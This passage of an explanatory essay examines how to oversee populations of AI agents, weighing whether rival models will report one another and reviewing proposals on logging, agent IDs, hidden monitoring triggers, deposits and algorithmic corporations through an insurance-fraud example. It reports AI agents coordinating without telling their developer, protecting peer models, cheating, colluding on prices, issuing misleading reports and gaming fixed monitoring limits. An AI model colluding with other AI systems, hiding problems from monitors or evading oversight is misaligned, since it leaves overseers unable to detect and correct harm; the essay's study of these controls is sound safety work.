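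The July incident comes close to this case, since nearly all the agents ran on one model and none warned a person. *Fragments* (Fowler, 2026) quotes a conversation in which the journalist Ezra Klein and the AI policy researcher Helen Toner note that the agents never asked OpenAI whether it wanted them to coordinate. The incident counts against the idea that copies will police one another without instructions, but it is weaker evidence about copies with clear instructions to report, since OpenAI hadn't set the agents up to monitor one another. Some agents did object to cheating in the Google DeepMind experiment, where they had a channel for complaints.

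Control of the rewards is the easiest premise to meet here, because one company runs every copy and can retrain the model or shut it down. This control lasts only as long as the copies can't prevent the company from doing so.

### Five models from rival firms

Suppose that five companies train models on similar data and each company's model monitors the others. The models are still separate, because each has a different owner that can reward it, change it or answer for it in court. A company may also profit from exposing a competitor's faults. But the profit goes to the company, and its model has a reason to report those faults only if the company trains or instructs it to.

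The five models may also differ in ability. Brin's proposal requires rivals of roughly equal strength. If one company moves far ahead, the other four models may not understand what its model is doing. Models trained on similar data may also share blind spots, as Goel and colleagues' results suggest, or a tendency to protect one another, as in the peer-preservation experiments.

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) considers a person who consults several AI models, none of which fully shares that person's goals. It shows mathematically that competition between the models can give the person nearly as good a result as a perfectly aligned model would. The main condition is that some weighted average of the models' goals, perhaps after adding a constant, comes close to the person's own. In one version, the person tests all the models and then uses only the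 best, which gives each company a reason to make its model more useful.

Their example is a doctor who consults models built by drug companies. In the version below, which uses invented numbers, each model adds 4 points to its own company's drug.

| Treatment | Value to the patient | Score from the maker of drug A | Score from the maker of drug B | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 6 | 10 | 6 | 8 |
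| Drug B | 8 | 8 | 12 | 10 |
| No drug | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

If the doctor is choosing between the two drugs, the biases cancel out because the average is exactly 2 points too high for both, so it correctly favours drug B. But the patient would do best with no drug, and the average doesn't show this because both companies want to sell a drug. No other weighting would put "no drug" ahead of both drugs.

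Competition between the five firms' models could therefore correct biases that differ between firms, such as a preference for a firm's own products, but not a bias that all five models share, such as a reluctance to see AI systems shut down. Collina and colleagues found some evidence that real models differ enough to be useful together. In opinion surveys, a weighted mix of models' answers matched individual people's answers more closely than any single model's did, across a wide range of questions. The surveys didn't test whether the models would report one another.

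The result also assumes that each company chooses its best strategy separately, so it doesn't cover what the models could gain through an agreement. No one controls all the rewards either, since each company decides how to treat its own model. A company may prefer to keep quiet about a fault that its own model shares.

### Which disagreements are about capability and which are about design

Brin's proposal requires people to hold something of value that AI systems can't take, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect this to stop being true. Whether AI systems can seize the rewards depends on how capable they are, and so does whether they could verify one another's honesty by inspecting their internal workings. Experiments on current models can't settle either question for superintelligence, but they could show a trend. For instance, researchers could repeat the pricing experiments with increasingly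 capable models and check whether it takes more and more sellers to prevent collusion.

People can already decide whether the systems keep memories, share a model or communicate freely. An insurer could use a different developer's model as its monitor, keep it from exchanging messages with the assessor and clear its memory before each batch of claims. This is the strongest part of Drexler's case, because these measures don't depend on the systems' goodwill. The main doubt is whether companies would accept these limits, since agents with memory and shared files are often more useful.

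Drexler thinks people can get very capable work from systems that have no lasting goals. If he is right, good design could continue to prevent collusion as capabilities grow. Yudkowsky expects any system strong enough to matter to be capable of cooperating with others like it, in which case the same design would work for a while and then fail. The failure might come without warning, because a system that intended to collude later would have good reason to report its rivals' minor offences in the meantime.

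## Overseeing a whole population of AI systems

An insurer can choose its own monitor and limit what that monitor remembers, but it can't make those choices for its suppliers' agents. When agents from several firms work on the same claim, people need to know which agent did what and to spot patterns that don't show up in any single agent's behaviour. They also need to be able to stop one part of the system without halting the rest, and to hold someone responsible for any harm.

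### One misleading report and three partial records

Suppose the insurer pays a roofing company to inspect damaged houses. An inspector notes that a leak is about two years old. The roofer's agent, which has instructions to win repair work, writes a report attributing the leak to last week's storm. It sends the report through a claims exchange, which a third firm runs to pass documents between repairers and insurers. The insurer's reader copies the stated cause into the claim record, the assessor approves the claim, and the payment agent sends $9,000.

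| Firm | What its records contain | What it can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Roofer | The inspector's note, the agent's instructions and the report | How the insurer used the report |
| Exchange | The report, and all other reports from the same sender | The inspector's note and the payment |
| Insurer | The report, its own agents' logs and the payment | The inspector's note, and reports to other insurers |

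The insurer's records show nothing wrong, because its agents handled a plausible report as instructed. Only the roofer has the note that contradicts the report, and only the exchange can tell whether other insurers have received similar reports.

Reid and colleagues set out controls for each of their three governance settings and identify who can apply them.

| Setting | Who can apply controls | Where one organisation's reach ends |
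|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | The organisation that runs all the agents | At its own boundary |
| Federated governance | Each organisation for its own agents, and the shared agreement or platform for what passes between them | At other members' agents and logs |
| Open environments | Each organisation for its own agents, with anything wider depending on voluntary cooperation | At any agent whose owner it can't identify |

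### What the insurer can do alone

The insurer can log every action, handoff and intermediate result inside its own pipeline. It can also give each running instance its own ID and link it to a named employee. Without separate IDs, investigators couldn't tell identical copies apart in the log. Even with a complete log, they may not find a culprit, because harm can come from a series of reasonable steps. Reid and colleagues therefore suggest deciding in advance who is accountable for each part of the process.

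Permissions can also fail, less obviously, when one agent asks another to act for it. The assessor may not be allowed to send money, but it can ask the payment agent to do so, and the payment agent may assume the request is legitimate. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. The insurer can reduce the risk by giving each agent only the authority its task requires and making the payment agent check that authority when it pays.

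It isn't enough for an agent to check its limits once at the start of a task, because they can change. In one of Reid and colleagues' examples, a company lowers its purchasing agent's spending limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation that lasts several days. The agent checked its limit only at the beginning, so it agrees to a price above the new limit.

Stopping an agent can leave its helpers running. If an orchestrator has started ten workers, the shutdown signal has to reach all ten, with a time limit on each worker as a backup. The people who check the agents' work also need protection from overwork, because tired reviewers start approving everything. Reid and colleagues recommend capping each reviewer's workload and slowing or pausing low-priority agents when the queue gets too long. They also suggest planting errors to see whether reviewers still catch them.

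With these controls, the insurer could quickly trace the $9,000 to the roofer's report. It could hold other payments that rely on the same roofer and let unrelated claims go ahead. But it couldn't read the inspector's note or stop the roofer's agent from sending reports to other insurers.

### What the firms can do together

The exchange can make rules for all its members. It could require every agent to have an ID that any member can check, and require each firm to sign the records of its own agents' actions. Investigators could then combine these records using a shared log that reveals any later changes. In this case, they would see the inspector's note about an old leak, followed by a report from the roofer's agent that blamed the storm. They would also see that the exchange delivered the report unchanged, so the error must have arisen at the roofer.

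Reid and colleagues point out that a signature commits a firm to a record but doesn't prove the record is true. The roofer could also leave out the inspector's note, so the exchange would have to require the original note with every report.

The firms also need to agree on what "storm damage" means, because agents can use the same label for different things, even in a standard form. If the roofer applies that label to any damage found after a storm, the report misled the insurer unintentionally, and a shared definition would be a better remedy than a penalty.

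The exchange can also notice patterns that individual insurers can't. Suppose storms usually cause 60% of the leaks that roofers inspect. The roofer's agent has sent five reports to each of eight insurers, blaming a storm in all 40. If the cases are independent, an honest roofer would produce five such reports in a row about 8% of the time, so each insurer has little reason to be suspicious. The chance of 40 in a row is about 1 in 750 million. However, the cases may well not be independent, because one storm can damage 40 roofs in the same town. Before acting, the exchange should compare this roofer's reports with those of others working nearby.

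Shared rules can also give people time to step in. An insurer can't by itself force another firm to return a payment, so Reid and colleagues suggest a waiting period before a transaction becomes final. They also argue that monitoring for collusion has to be compulsory, because firms usually profit when their agents collude.

### When nobody governs the whole

Suppose instead that the report arrives through the insurer's public website, from an agent that claims to represent a roofer. The insurer may have no contract with the sender and no exchange it can ask for records. Reid and colleagues advise treating such an agent as untrustworthy, however cooperative it seems. The insurer can give very limited powers to its own agents that handle the outside agent's messages, and treat everything in those messages as information to check, never as instructions to follow. It could also have a person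 inspect the roof before it makes any large payment.

An AI agent's good reputation may mean little, because one owner can create many agents that praise one another, which is called a Sybil attack. Reid and colleagues cite security researchers who found only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, or roughly 88 agents per owner.

Reliable IDs would help, and the technical standards for them already exist, but there is no issuer that everyone trusts. Reid and colleagues compare this with the situation for websites before Let's Encrypt began issuing free security certificates automatically. No organisation does the same for AI agents. Cancelling an ID is also difficult if no central body can tell everyone that it is no longer valid. IDs that expire quickly reduce this problem but don't suit agents that run for months.

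Nobody can stop the whole population either. The insurer can disconnect its own agents, but a harmful program in a public directory could still reach agents at many other firms. Reid and colleagues note that it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it shut down a service that many others relied on.

### A designed market with hidden triggers

In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose building the controls into the environment where agents interact. Besides fraud, they are concerned that AI with general human-level abilities might first emerge from a group of less capable agents with complementary skills, in which case testing each agent separately could miss it.

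Their proposal has four layers: a carefully designed market, minimum safety standards for each agent, monitoring of the whole group, and outside regulation. The market would be a controlled space with limited connections to the internet and the financial system. To enter, an agent would need an ID linked to a legal owner. Agents would pay for harm they cause to others. For example, an agent that filled a shared database with near-duplicates would pay a higher fee, because the duplicates make the database slower and less accurate for everyone else.

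Monitors would track indicators for the whole population, such as a sudden rise in transactions between agents, one group taking an unusual share of the computing power, or agents creating new agents unusually fast. They would also look for a tightly connected core of agents that was becoming much better at solving problems. The response could start with slowing particular agents and go as far as pausing all non-essential activity. Stopping one agent would require tracking any work it had passed to others, and the system would need a safe way to restart after a false alarm.

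Fixed limits are easy to game. If the claims exchange pauses any sender that files more than 50 reports a day, a dishonest agent that knows the rule can file 50 false ones every day without being paused. Tomašev and colleagues therefore recommend triggers that change over time and are hidden from participants, as in a financial audit.

Suppose the exchange secretly picks a new limit from 1 to 50 at random each day, and cancels all of a sender's reports for the day if the sender exceeds it. The dishonest agent then does best by filing 25 or 26 reports, which gets only 13 through on average. But an honest sender that files ten reports will exceed the limit on 18% of days. A better system would look at more than the number of reports, but honest firms would still find it hard to challenge a decision based on a secret rule. The exchange could announce how often it investigates but keep secret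 what triggers an investigation, which would preserve some of the deterrent effect of a public commitment.

Tomašev and colleagues also suggest that agents deposit money before taking on high-stakes work and lose it if an independent AI overseer finds them malicious or negligent. In the inspection game, if a false report earns the roofer $2,000 in profit and has a 20% chance of detection, the deposit must be at least $8,000 to deter it. Forty open reports would tie up $320,000, which could drive small roofers out of the market.

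The market's controls also conflict with its usefulness. The market is useful only if agents' work affects the outside world, but every connection to that world is a possible route for harm. Tomašev and colleagues want people to approve important actions, but they acknowledge that agents could overwhelm or manipulate those people. They propose the design without testing it and say many of its parts still need development.

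### Making someone answerable

Arbel and colleagues think that tracing an agent to its owner (thin identity) won't be enough, because owners can't predict or supervise everything their agents do. In their view, the law also needs a way to deter the agents themselves, which requires sorting them by their goals (thick identity).

Arbel and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna gets the blame for whatever Betty does, and Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If both are satisfied when either one succeeds, only punishing both will deter them. A court would therefore have to know whether the twins shared the same goals.

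With AI agents this is especially hard to establish:

- Agents work in swarms.
- Agents built on different companies' models work together.
- An agent's model and instructions can change bit by bit.
- Instances can appear and disappear within minutes.
- Copying can leave no clear original.
- People can't reliably read an agent's goals from its parameters.

Their remedy is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a legal entity that people own and AI systems run. It could own property, sign contracts and face lawsuits. The agent in charge would hold a secret digital key that let it act for the A-corp, and could give other agents more limited permissions. It might let one agent read files, for example, and another spend up to $100. The law would treat everything done with the key or these permissions as the A-corp's own act, so a court wouldn't need to work out which instance was responsible.

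In the roofing case, the report would carry the A-corp's digital credential, which the insurer's software could check against a public registry in a fraction of a second. If the report proved false, the insurer could sue the A-corp, but the A-corp's owners would normally lose no more than they had invested. If the A-corp had $20,000 and its 40 false reports had each led to a $9,000 payment, the insurers would have lost $360,000 and could recover at most $20,000 from the A-corp. Under existing law, courts can sometimes make the owners pay the rest, for instance if they underfunded the company or ordered the wrongdoing.

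A-corps offer a fairly direct solution to thin identity, but the argument that they also solve thick identity is more speculative. Arbel and colleagues reason that agents need money and computing power to achieve their goals, so an A-corp's managing agent will share control only with agents that have the same goals. A-corps that choose badly will waste their resources and fail. The survivors should behave like single agents with consistent goals, so a fine would give them a reason to behave better.

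Arbel and colleagues built an online simulation to show that language models respond to changes in legal penalties. That supports part of the argument but doesn't show that A-corps would organise themselves in this way. The process also depends on bad A-corps failing over time, so it offers little protection against a single catastrophic act.

Arbel and colleagues don't expect voluntary registration to be enough. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car has no chance to check the AI's credentials beforehand. Some agents will present false credentials, and some businesses will prefer not to check or will want to keep the transaction secret. Arbel and colleagues therefore think the law should eventually require agents to register before taking economically significant actions, and require businesses to verify them. A lighter version could start with high-risk fields such as finance and healthcare.

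### The costs of central monitoring

An exchange that can see every member's business and pause any of them has a great deal of power. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people or a group of AI agents could take over such infrastructure and disable its safeguards or use them as a weapon. Less dramatically, a large insurer that owned the exchange could delay a rival's claims and blame a secret trigger. Tomašev and colleagues recommend several independent oversight bodies, and at least one of them would need to see the secret rules.

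**Privacy.** Combining the three firms' records would give more people and agents access to photographs of customers' homes and to their payment details. Telling agents to be discreet isn't a reliable safeguard. Reid and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which models leaked private information in roughly 40% of meeting-summary tests despite explicit privacy instructions. Newer models may do better, but it would be safer to keep unnecessary details out of the system. The exchange can look for suspicious patterns using claim numbers and the wording of reports, without customers' names or bank details.

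Arbel and colleagues compare their system to credit cards, which let a shop confirm that a card is valid while the bank keeps the customer's details. But they also want A-corps' ownership to be public, and it isn't clear how much privacy that would leave someone who uses an agent for personal matters.

**Dependence on the monitors.** If eight insurers rely on the exchange to detect false reports, one blind spot in its monitor can affect all eight. Tomašev and colleagues expect their four layers to provide robust protection if the layers fail for largely unrelated reasons. That is less likely if several layers use the same model.

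People may also lose the skills they need to notice when a monitor is wrong. Reid and colleagues suggest leaving some decisions to people to keep them in practice. They also advise developers against training agents on monitors' scores, because this could teach the agents to hide problems.

### What is in use and what is only proposed

Measures that a single organisation can apply are the most developed. Reid and colleagues report that the technology for linking agents to their owners is mature, and that AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, already requires execution logs. Measures that depend on many organisations are mostly at an early stage.

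| Measure | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Logs, owner-linked IDs and limited permissions within one organisation | Available now |
| Payments that identify the buyer as an AI agent | In use, including Mastercard's Agent Pay, launched in Australia in January |
| Shared test environments for different companies' agents | In development |
| Public reputation systems for agents | In early development, with none yet able to resist both fake identities and a bias towards praise |
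| A widely trusted public issuer of agent IDs | Does not exist |
| Emergency stops that work across platforms | Proposed, based on those in stock markets |
| Monitoring of whole populations in open environments | Proposed, with the methods still at an early stage |
| A-corps and their registry | Proposed, though Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise some organisations governed by software |

If the roofer's report arrived today, the insurer could trace its own payment, hold similar payments and make a claim against the roofing company under their contract. The insurer would probably need the roofer's cooperation or a court order to read the inspector's note.
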